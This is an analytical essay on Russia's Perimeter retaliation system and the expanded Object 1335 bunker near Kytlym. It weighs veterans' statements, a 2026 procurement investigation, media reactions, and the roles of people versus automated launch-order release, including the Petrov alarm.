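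Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote in a 2025 publication that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation. Little is publicly known about Andreyev, including what work he did and how he learned the date. According to Khalin, the trial watches were still being prepared in 2022, so the two accounts fit together only if "trial operation" began before the watches did. That is plausible, because engineers normally run new equipment for some time before a duty crew depends on it.

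Khalin wrote again in 2026 that the facility had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike." In a fuller statement, which the Dossier Center found and Podvig quotes in Russian, he says that after the upgrade the system can work "both in automated and in automatic mode." Khodorkovsky paraphrases what appears to be the same passage as saying that Russia's military and political leadership now has virtually reliable technical means of retaliating in either mode.

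Khalin's statement is the best evidence so far that the equipment can issue the launch order without an officer. Korobushin's words survive only in English notes, but Khalin wrote in Russian under his own name, so the wording is his. He also presented the two adjectives as alternatives, so he cannot have confused them.

Khodorkovsky's reading, that the second mode needs no further decision by an officer in the command post, is the natural one. "Automatic" could refer only to the last stage, in which silo missiles fire without their crews. But that stage has worked this way since 1985, whether or not an officer gives the order, so Khalin would have had no reason to present two modes if he had meant the silos.

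Khalin's claim is narrower than some of the headlines about it. He wrote about what the equipment can do, and the leadership would first have to put it in automatic mode. He is not known to have said that anyone has done so, even in an exercise, or to have specified which mode is normal. It is also unclear how much of this was new. If Khodorkovsky's paraphrase is close to the original, "now" may refer to the equipment's reliability, and a less reliable automatic mode could have existed before the upgrade.

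Khalin also had reasons to praise the result, since he had led part of the work and was writing for men who had spent their careers in the same force. "Virtually reliable" is what a proud developer would say. Pride might have led him to exaggerate how well the automatic mode works, but it is less likely to have led him to invent the mode. The larger weakness is that he is the only witness to it. The Insider's summary of Andreyev's publication gives the date of combat duty but does not mention modes.

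### The 2026 investigation

The articles by Khalin and Andreyev reached a wider public on 26 September 2026, when Danwatch, *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center published a joint investigation of Object 1335. The investigation had begun with more than two million Russian military procurement documents, which Danwatch copied from a public database over many months of 2024. The Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access, but the reporters got round the restrictions with scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The collection includes hundreds of original floor plans of Rocket Forces bases around the country.

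For Object 1335, the reporters combined these records with satellite images and photographs soldiers had posted online. Danwatch also interviewed former soldiers from the base and a Russian major general. If that general was Khalin, the interview and the articles come from the same witness.

The bunker lies under a granite mountain near Kytlym, a settlement of about 2,000 people with a single road in. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site summarising the *Sunday Times* article, describes a gate in the mountainside that soldiers guard around the clock with a machine-gun turret. The purchases were so useful because the tunnels are hard to see until a visitor is close.

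From 2018 the Defence Ministry placed thousands of orders for the site. Danwatch calculates that by 2024 the military had bought enough steel for three Eiffel towers, enough cement for a building of 30 to 40 storeys, and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. The Insider puts the steel at about 20,000 tonnes. The buying peaked in 2020 and 2021. In 2020 the contractors used 361.4 kilometres of cable, 5,429 light fixtures, 30 transformers and 160 ventilation units.

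At least 24 underground chambers appear in the plans and records. The main entrance is about 2.5 kilometres in a straight line from the emergency exit. Per Goltermann, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, estimated that the concrete would cover at least 150,000 square metres. That is enough to line about 7.5 kilometres of a tunnel five metres wide and five metres high, including its floor and ceiling.

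Some of the smaller purchases, including earthquake-resistant air conditioning and filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination, are more informative than the steel. Computers need cooling and may need protection from shock, but only people need protection from nerve gas, so the military evidently expects people to live and work inside the mountain during a war. This supports Yarynich's account of a duty crew, though equipment that could act without a crew would also need one for maintenance.

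According to the wall poster on the history of the unit that operates the site, construction "continues to the present day" under presidential decrees, government resolutions and decisions of the defence minister. The poster, the officers' articles and the purchase records together give a fairly continuous history.

| Date | Object 1335 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1980 | Engineers propose a post with "absolute" protection, and a design bureau starts looking for a site | Unit poster, in Podvig |
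| 1982 | Construction begins, and by the poster's account has continued ever since | Unit poster, in Podvig |
| After 2005 | Khalin takes part in an upgrade | Podvig |
| 2018 | Large-scale purchases begin | Danwatch |
| 2020–2021 | Purchases peak | The Insider |
| 2022 | Khalin writes that trial combat duty is in preparation | The Insider |
| 2023 | The facility goes on combat duty, according to Andreyev | The Insider |
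| 2024 | Last year of the purchases that Danwatch counted | Danwatch |

### What the purchase records cannot establish

A contract for cable does not specify which signals the cable will carry. According to BFM.ru (2026), the website of a Russian business radio station, *The Sunday Times* acknowledged that it could not confirm the exact purpose of individual parts of the complex. The records are very good evidence that Russia expanded a deep bunker and equipped it to survive, but they do not show that the bunker controls Perimeter. That conclusion depends on the veterans' articles and on what specialists already knew about the mountain.

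The records also probably omit the most sensitive equipment. The Defence Ministry can buy lamps and cement through a public database without giving much away, but it would presumably order coding equipment, sensors and launch-control computers through secret channels. The investigation could therefore find thousands of orders for construction materials and none for the device that decides whether to send a launch order, even if such a device exists. For this reason, neither a lack of suspicious electronics in the files nor the 20,000 tonnes of steel is evidence for or against Khalin's account.

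The procurement files go back only to 2011, so they cannot show how much the military built in earlier decades. Danwatch gathered them during 2024, so the end of the series in that year does not mean that the work stopped. Within those limits, the surge after 2018 looks real, though the project had been going on for 36 years if the poster is accurate.

### The Sirena-M command missile

The bunker's order still has to reach the silos. InternetUA's summary of the *Sunday Times* article describes one route, in which Object 1335 could send a long-wave radio signal to mobile command missiles, much as in the chain that Blair described in 1993. This would explain why the builders cared so much about whether radio waves could pass through the rock.

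Russia has been planning a new missile for this chain. Khodorkovsky reports that Sirena-M, a successor to the mobile Sirena, would use the Yars, the country's main modern intercontinental missile, with delivery planned by 2025. He does not say that it was delivered, and no report of a test or a first regiment has come to light. Russian weapons programmes often run late, so the target date is weak evidence that Sirena-M is in service.

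A replacement makes sense because Sirena uses the Topol, which Russia has been retiring. A Defence Ministry notice in the 2022 issue of *Veteran-Raketchik* reports that six of the eight formations with mobile missiles had finished switching to newer types, and that the Bologoye division, which still had the Topol, would soon begin switching to the Yars. Once the last Topol regiments are gone, the command missile would be the only reason to keep making parts and training crews for that type.

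Replacing Sirena may do more to keep Perimeter working than expanding Object 1335. Other posts could still issue the order if one bunker failed, but if the Sirena wore out without a successor, Russia might have no working command missiles. Perimeter, in Podvig's narrow sense of the name, would then no longer exist. Replacing the missile would not change who gives the order.

The ordinary network was changing at the same time. Another notice in the same issue reports that the Rocket Forces had switched completely to digital transmission and had installed the equipment in command posts down to division level. The stated purpose was to shorten the control cycle and improve officers' decisions. The notice does not mention Perimeter, but a backup built in the 1980s would have had to work alongside this new equipment, which is reason enough to modernise it.

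### Whether anything was reactivated

Danwatch wrote in its headline that Russia had "reactivated" a doomsday system, and in its article that military analysts had for decades believed Object 1335 to be dormant. Podvig immediately rejected this, telling The Insider that "the facility was indeed built" but "nothing was ever deactivated." He considers the Dossier Center's version the best of the three, partly because it does not describe the facility as reactivated, and he discloses that it quotes him.

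Podvig is right on this point, at least about Perimeter as a whole. Karakaev's confirmation, the Sirena division of 2016 and Yesin's interview all came before the bunker returned to combat duty, if Andreyev's date of 2023 is correct.

Andreyev's date is harder to reconcile with Podvig's claim about the bunker itself. Podvig concludes from the poster that the site had been operating for some time and was never deactivated, whereas a 2023 start of combat duty suggests that it was off duty before. Both accounts can be true if Andreyev was describing the expanded complex or its new control equipment, while the older installation kept working beside it. The military may also have taken the old post off duty during the heaviest construction and relied on other posts. In that case, "reactivated" would accurately describe that one bunker but not the Perimeter system.

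Podvig also argues that the upgrade did not change how the command system works in principle, although it probably expanded the facility's capabilities. This argument is weaker because it depends on his view that the system could already operate automatically in the 1980s, which the 1985 party memorandum does not establish. If Khalin and his colleagues gave the command post its first working automatic mode, the upgrade did change how the system works in principle, whether or not the leadership ever uses that mode.

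Rossiyskaya Gazeta quotes two Western specialists who explain the work by fear of the United States. Jeffrey Lewis thinks that growing American capabilities worry Russia. Tom Røseth suggests that the Russians are protecting the site against every kind of attack, and he mentions the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. That attack cannot have prompted the construction, because American aircraft first dropped those bombs on Iran in June 2025, four years after purchases for Object 1335 had peaked. But the bombs are older than the attack, and Russian planners certainly knew about them.

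Podvig sees no "paranoia" in the project and regards a command system that can survive an attack as a normal and even essential part of running nuclear forces. Lewis's explanation does not really conflict with this, since any country that plans to ride out an attack must keep pace with the weapons that might destroy its command posts. The age of the equipment may explain much of the rest of the project. Timoshenko recalled that engineers had to patch the leaders' own communication system after 1993, and equipment from the same period inside a mountain probably would not have lasted better.

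### Replies from Moscow and its allies

Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper, reported the findings on 27 September without disputing them. A day later, Rodina wrote of a "new bunker" under the mountain, though an expansion of the old one is a better description.

Rossiyskaya Gazeta then added its own explanation, which goes well beyond what Khalin said. According to the newspaper, an autonomous control system, which it describes as complex software based on artificial intelligence, decides whether to launch the command missiles. The system uses warning radars and sensors for seismic activity, radiation and air pressure, and can determine that Russia is under nuclear attack and act without a command from the Defence Ministry. Alternatively, the leaders can set Perimeter on a timer after a warning, and it will act unless they switch it off in time.

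The newspaper gives no source for this passage, which would be major news if it came from an official. The timer matches the design that Soviet planners rejected. The article ends by quoting "Vladimir Yarynin," whom it calls one of the system's developers, as saying that he knows of no reliable way to disable Perimeter. No such developer appears in any other account, and the name looks like a garbled version of Valery Yarynich, whose own account contradicts the newspaper's. A writer who had talked to people in the Rocket Forces would probably have got Yarynich's name right. The newspaper also says Russia would retaliate with the full might of the Rocket Forces, whereas Yesin expected few missiles to be left.

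Lenta.ru (2026), a Russian news site, repeated another account of the mechanism, from the nationalist outlet Tsargrad. A burst of gamma radiation starts the procedure, and if no command arrives within 20 minutes, a command missile sends the launch signal. Yarynich gave Thompson a nearly opposite account, in which the system switches itself off after a quiet interval if a line to the General Staff still works. The article also quotes Stanislav Krapivnik, a former American army officer, who praises the system because nobody can bribe or frighten thousands of sensors, but he offers no evidence that any decision is left to the sensors.

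The same Lenta.ru report nevertheless says, as Podvig does, that there is no sign that anyone switched Perimeter off after the mid-1980s. It cites the military commentator Alexander Mikhailov, who recalled that under Boris Yeltsin, Russia removed targets in NATO countries from its missiles' flight plans. Mikhailov regarded this as mostly a political gesture. It changed where the missiles would fly but not the means of ordering them to launch.

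Colonel Mikhail Khodarenok, writing on state television's website, Vesti, focused mainly on the message to Washington. He said the likely enemy keeps devising strikes that would paralyse the Russian leadership and so spare the attacker any retaliation. "This will never happen," he said, because Perimeter exists to prevent it, and the enemy will suffer unacceptable damage whatever happens. He did not mention Object 1335's new equipment or Khalin's two modes.

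Other outlets attacked the story. On 29 September, Sputnik Serbia (2026), the Serbian service of a Russian state news agency, dismissed the claims about a renewed bunker and a reactivated Perimeter as disinformation. Its denial of reactivation agrees with Podvig, but its denial of a renewed bunker contradicts a government newspaper in Moscow, two Russian officers and a very large number of purchase orders. Sputnik may have contradicted them because its readers were abroad, where the story made Russia look threatening, rather than because it had different information.

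Alexei Arbatov, a leading Russian arms-control scholar and a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, was more cautious. BFM.ru, which misprints his first name as Alexander, reports that he considered the foreign accounts of the secret system mostly assumptions. That is a fair judgement of what they say about the purpose of particular tunnels and cables, but it does not refute the most important claim, which a Russian general made in a Russian newspaper and the foreign reporters only repeated.

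The Belarusian outlet SB News called the *Sunday Times* article propaganda but accepted Perimeter's existence as confirmed. It blamed the newspaper for suggesting that artificial intelligence now helps to run the system, and ridiculed the idea as "another horror story about Skynet," the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Rossiyskaya Gazeta had printed much the same suggestion as fact ten weeks earlier.

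Neither the Kremlin nor the Defence Ministry is known to have commented on the investigation. The closest to a comment was a remark by Vladimir Putin at the Valdai discussion club on 1 October, five days after the articles appeared. Vesti reports that he was speaking about the spread of artificial intelligence in weapons. He said an ordinary algorithm would have treated the warning that Stanislav Petrov doubted in 1983 as direct grounds for a retaliatory strike.

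SB News presented this as an answer to the story about Perimeter. But in the published reports Putin did not mention Perimeter, and Petrov's alarm came from satellites, long before any warhead could have landed. Khalin's automatic mode would act only after its programmed conditions were met. Every detailed account of the system includes nuclear explosions on Russian soil among those conditions. A president could oppose letting a machine decide whether a satellite warning is real and still approve of one that retaliates after confirmed explosions.

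## Which decisions people still make

Putin's remark about Petrov concerned a satellite warning, while the automatic mode Khalin described would take over in a bunker after warheads had landed. Several decisions lie between those two moments, and asking whether Perimeter is automatic treats them as one. The accounts are easier to compare at four points: judging the warning, issuing the preliminary command, releasing the launch order from the reserve command post, and firing the surviving missiles. The third is the only point where the accounts openly conflict about who acts.

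### Who acts at each point

| | Judging the warning | Issuing the preliminary command | Releasing the launch order | Firing the surviving missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Radar must confirm the satellite report; people not stated | Activation in a crisis; by whom not stated | Sensors, with no button to push | Missiles, on codes from the command missiles |
| Yarynich | Leaders, who can wait if the warning is doubtful | A senior official | Duty crew, which "can" launch | Missiles, automatically, as Blair reported from him |
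| Podvig | Computers, then officers at several command centres | President, defence minister and chief of the General Staff | A reserve post; its operators' freedom is "unknown" | Silo missiles, without their crews |
| Karakaev | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Perimeter delivers the command; any role for crews not stated |
| Khalin | Not stated | Not stated | An officer in automated mode, equipment in automatic mode | Not stated |

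In his published words, Khalin only names the two modes. His entry relies on the ordinary meaning of the Russian adjectives and on Khodorkovsky's reading of them. Podvig relies heavily on Yarynich's book, so their two rows are not independent.

In Soviet times, computers and people shared responsibility for judging the warning. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that satellites could detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but the Rocket Forces did not treat the attack as confirmed until radar had picked up the trajectory, about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. He considered this more than enough time, even if the leaders took over ten minutes to decide. Ten minutes for the decision, the 13 seconds he allowed for sending the order and the 60 seconds his silo missiles needed would leave less than three minutes.

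No account says that a machine issues the preliminary command. Khromov told Podvig in 2002 that Soviet designers had studied how many people should take part in the decision, and that they wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact. That target did not address the risk that leaders with the authority to act would believe a false report.

There is little evidence of how leaders would behave at this point. On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the next day President Yeltsin announced that he had used his Cheget terminal to talk to the military leadership. Podvig doubts this. No disinterested source confirmed it, and there is some evidence that officials showed Yeltsin how the terminal worked only the day after the launch. Nobody has suggested that Yeltsin sent the preliminary command.

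The fourth point may involve more people than the usual description of Perimeter suggests. Silo missiles fire without their crews. Later command missiles can also reach mobile regiments, submarines and bombers, but Podvig does not say that these would act without their crews, and a bomber needs a crew to fly it. No public account establishes whether the crew of a mobile launcher or a submarine must act. These weapons are harder to find than silos, so the missiles most likely to survive may be the ones whose crews still have a choice.

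### The release rule and two cases

The conditions that Podvig gives for a reserve command post, together with Yarynich's crew, fit into one line:

> release = preliminary command AND confirmed explosions AND lost contact AND crew consent

All four terms have to be true at once. Automatic mode removes the last one:

> release = preliminary command AND confirmed explosions AND lost contact

No Russian source has published the rule in this form, and two of the terms are simplifications. "Confirmed explosions" means that instrument readings indicate explosions. "Lost contact" stands for the conclusion the post is supposed to reach, that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone.

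Under this rule, the crew can prevent a launch that the other three conditions allow, but it cannot cause one that they forbid. In practice, that depends on whether equipment enforces the other conditions. It enforces the first, because the system physically cannot transmit a launch order without the preliminary command. It is unknown whether equipment also enforces the second and third. If they are only items on the crew's checklist, frightened officers could skip them and release the order too early, and a machine would apply the rule more strictly than people would.

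Suppose a real decapitating strike destroys Moscow. The leaders see the warning, hold their conference call and send the preliminary command a few minutes before they die. The sensors register explosions and every line to the General Staff is dead, so the first three conditions are met. In automatic mode, the order goes out immediately, and the command missiles take off if the ordinary channels have failed. In automated mode, the order is held for the crew's decision, and no missile fires unless someone in any authorised post consents.

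If the warheads land before the leaders have sent the preliminary command, the first condition is not met and neither mode releases anything, however many explosions the sensors register. A stronger bunker would not change this. This is the best argument for sending the command early in a crisis, as Belyakov proposed, and it suggests that Perimeter is weakest against a surprise attack with a very short flight time. The General Staff may have a secret arrangement for this, but no witness has described one.

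Suppose the early-warning system falsely reports an attack. The leaders are unsure but send the preliminary command, since it launches nothing. A few minutes later, a technical fault cuts every link between Moscow and the reserve command post. The first and third conditions are now met, but there have been no explosions, so neither mode releases the order, whatever the crew thinks.

According to KPBS (2009), the system first looks for evidence of a nuclear hit and tries to reach the Defence Ministry only if it finds some. The timer design that Soviet planners rejected had no such test, and with it the same two faults would have started a war.

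The leaders soon realise that there was no attack, but the danger remains because they cannot reach the post to say so, and nobody has said how long a preliminary command stays in force. In automatic mode, a single false report of explosions would now be enough to release the order, while in automated mode the crew would also have to believe the report. The fourth term protects most against an accidental war in this situation.

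### Podvig's red light and the reply to it

Podvig thinks the crew adds little. If the rule is to issue the order when certain conditions hold, he questions whether it matters if an operator deep in a mountain turns the key after seeing a red light or the signal goes straight to the key's circuit. He worries more about the earlier steps, where officials assess the warning data and leaders issue the preliminary command. These steps already involve automation, and he argues that having people there may not help if they simply follow the machines.

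Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, gave a good reason for concentrating on the warning. An unauthorised launch or a faulty component usually departs from the normal sequence, so designers can anticipate it and build in a block. Russia's Signal command system, for example, lets the Rocket Forces' central post monitor individual silos and stop attempts at unauthorised access. A false warning, however, sets off the same sequence as a real attack. The same officers call the same leaders and the equipment works as it should, so a person has to notice that the report is wrong.

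This argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of his account. If Russia still waits for explosions before it retaliates, mistakes at the first two points do fairly little harm, because a false warning can lead at most to a preliminary command. Releasing the launch order is then the irreversible step, and it is odd to worry least about the people who take it. His argument is much stronger if Russia would fire on warning alone, as its doctrine has allowed since 2020. In 2006 he wrote as if both Moscow and Washington had kept that option during the Cold War, but he now says the Soviet Union never relied on it.

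He is right that in the automatic mode no one decides anything after the leaders send the preliminary command, but that is a reason to keep the crew.

Khodorkovsky's reply is that a person can hesitate, question the information and check it again. Hesitation has some value even if the crew eventually launches. In automatic mode the order goes out as soon as the three remaining conditions are met, although a technician might have restored a line to Moscow ten minutes later. Designers could program a delay, but they would have to choose its length in advance, without knowing whether one warhead or a thousand would land.

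Whether a crew can question the information depends on what its panel shows. If the panel has only a single red light, officers can check it only against what they remember of the news before they lost contact. If it shows each reading separately, they might notice that only one seismic station has reported an explosion, or that sensors detected a blast but no radiation. No witness has described the panel in enough detail to establish which readings the crew sees.

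A crew could also decide that the attack does not call for retaliation, just as Soviet leaders, in Podvig's account, might not have retaliated for a single detonation. Officers in a reserve post could make the same decision if their orders allowed it. A circuit could withhold retaliation only if someone had programmed a threshold, which would have to be based on a guess about a future war.

Podvig's 2025 paper is closer to this reply than to his red-light argument. He concludes there that, since the Soviet Union never adopted the automatic mode, a person would have had to weigh up the whole situation before releasing the order. Making that assessment involves much more than watching a light. Podvig may have meant the red light only as a description of the worst case, in which the instructions leave the crew nothing to assess.

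### The mistaken order of the 1970s

According to Podvig's retelling of an incident in Yarynich's 2003 book, a technical malfunction in the mid-1970s automatically generated an order to go on combat alert. The order seems to have reached the entire chain of the Rocket Forces, from the central command post down to the armies and divisions. Only one of about thirty command centres, a divisional one, put its unit on alert. The others recognised the order as an error and did not carry out the standard procedure.

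In his 2026 post, Podvig calls this an erroneous preliminary command. The term is Yarynich's, but according to a footnote in the 2025 paper, Yarynich used it in a different sense. The order raised the alert level, as commanders might do in a crisis, but did not authorise anybody to issue a launch order. Perimeter was also not yet in service. The incident therefore did not test any of the four points directly, and nobody came close to launching a missile.

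The incident is still good evidence that crews don't act automatically. The equipment issued an order, and nearly all the officers declined to follow the standard procedure for responding to it. Podvig himself cites it as an example of operators acting reasonably.

These officers had an easier choice than a Perimeter crew would have. An alert with no crisis under way probably looked suspicious to them, and if they had ignored a real order, someone could have repeated it.

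The one centre that obeyed also matters, because a single reserve post can release the launch order. If three posts held that authority, and each independently had the same one in thirty chance of acting on an error, the chance that at least one would act would be about one in ten. This figure is only an illustration, because a false order to raise the alert is a poor model for a false report of nuclear explosions. But it shows why a good record for most crews is not enough when one crew can act alone.

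A planner who feared a decapitating strike might draw the opposite lesson, that officers cannot be relied on to carry out an order they find hard to believe. That is probably too pessimistic, since a real order would most likely come during a crisis, when officers expected one. But this worry helps explain the appeal of a system that sends the launch order straight to the silos.

### Petrov's alarm

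Stanislav Petrov is usually credited with preventing a nuclear war on 26 September 1983 by recognising a satellite alarm as false. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, credited his "good judgment" and emphasised how tense relations were at the time. In a later post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig still praises Petrov's courage and accepts his account of that night, but doubts that Petrov saved the world. Podvig adds that, as far as he knows, Petrov never claimed that he had.

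According to Podvig, the alarm began when an algorithm reported one missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack." The system automatically sent this warning to the command centre of the early-warning army. Petrov's crew found no malfunction in the equipment or software, but the satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches. Petrov reported that he thought the alarm was false. A high-level commission later reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting conditions.

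Petrov based his decision partly on three considerations that did not come from the instruments. He thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely, he expected a real American attack to involve far more missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. The designers were particularly proud that computers, not people, assessed the satellite data, so Petrov was contradicting the part of the system they trusted most.

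Podvig doubts that the Soviet Union would have launched missiles if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. At least three levels of command stood above him: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. The alarm appears to have gone up through all of them automatically, so Petrov could not have held it back, and his report followed through the same chain. Podvig found no evidence that anyone higher up was preparing to treat the alarm as real. Even if they had done so, he argues, they could only have issued the preliminary command, and no missile would have flown without explosions on Soviet territory.

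Other false alarms support him. On 13 January 1978, while a senior party official was visiting a radar site in the Far East, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The computer showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 the early-warning system treated an American missile trajectory that it used for calibration as a real attack. Neither mistake started the retaliation procedure.

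Podvig wrote in 2022 that it was "certain" that someone would have recognised the alarm as false, but he admitted in the same post that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed it. By 2025 he was calling that recognition only "likely." The weaker claim is better because Petrov had seen the picture, and the officers above him might have reasoned differently if he had told them it was an attack.

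Under the release rule, Petrov's alarm could not have caused a launch in either mode. There were no explosions, so the second term was false. (Perimeter was not yet on duty, so this is a hypothetical test.)

Petrov's case helps show when a person is useful. He had a second source of data, the visual picture, which disagreed with the computer, and he knew enough about the world to find the computer's version implausible. His case therefore supports both Podvig's view that judgment matters when officers assess the warning and the reply that a crew is worth having if it can see the readings for itself.

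The background knowledge that helped Petrov could also mislead an officer. Podvig gives the example of 11 September 2001, when Russian strategic bombers were due to fly towards the United States and Canada in an exercise. The General Staff cancelled the flights after learning about the terrorist attacks. A false alarm that day would have looked much more convincing. A Perimeter crew would be in an even worse position, because the leaders send the preliminary command only when they suspect an attack or fear one is coming.

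Podvig's reassurance also depends on the Soviet Union having waited for explosions, and Korobushin disagreed with him about that. Both men use the term *otvetno-vstrechny udar*, which for Podvig means a launch during an attack, after the first warheads have exploded. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that the aim was a system able to launch as soon as it detected enemy launches, with radar confirming the attack before anything landed. Petrov's 1983 alarm would probably not have led to a launch under Korobushin's version either, because the radars would have detected no missiles. But if both the satellites and the radars had ever given a false alarm, the decision would have belonged to the officers assessing the warning and the leaders on the call, and no crew in a bunker would have had a chance to correct it.
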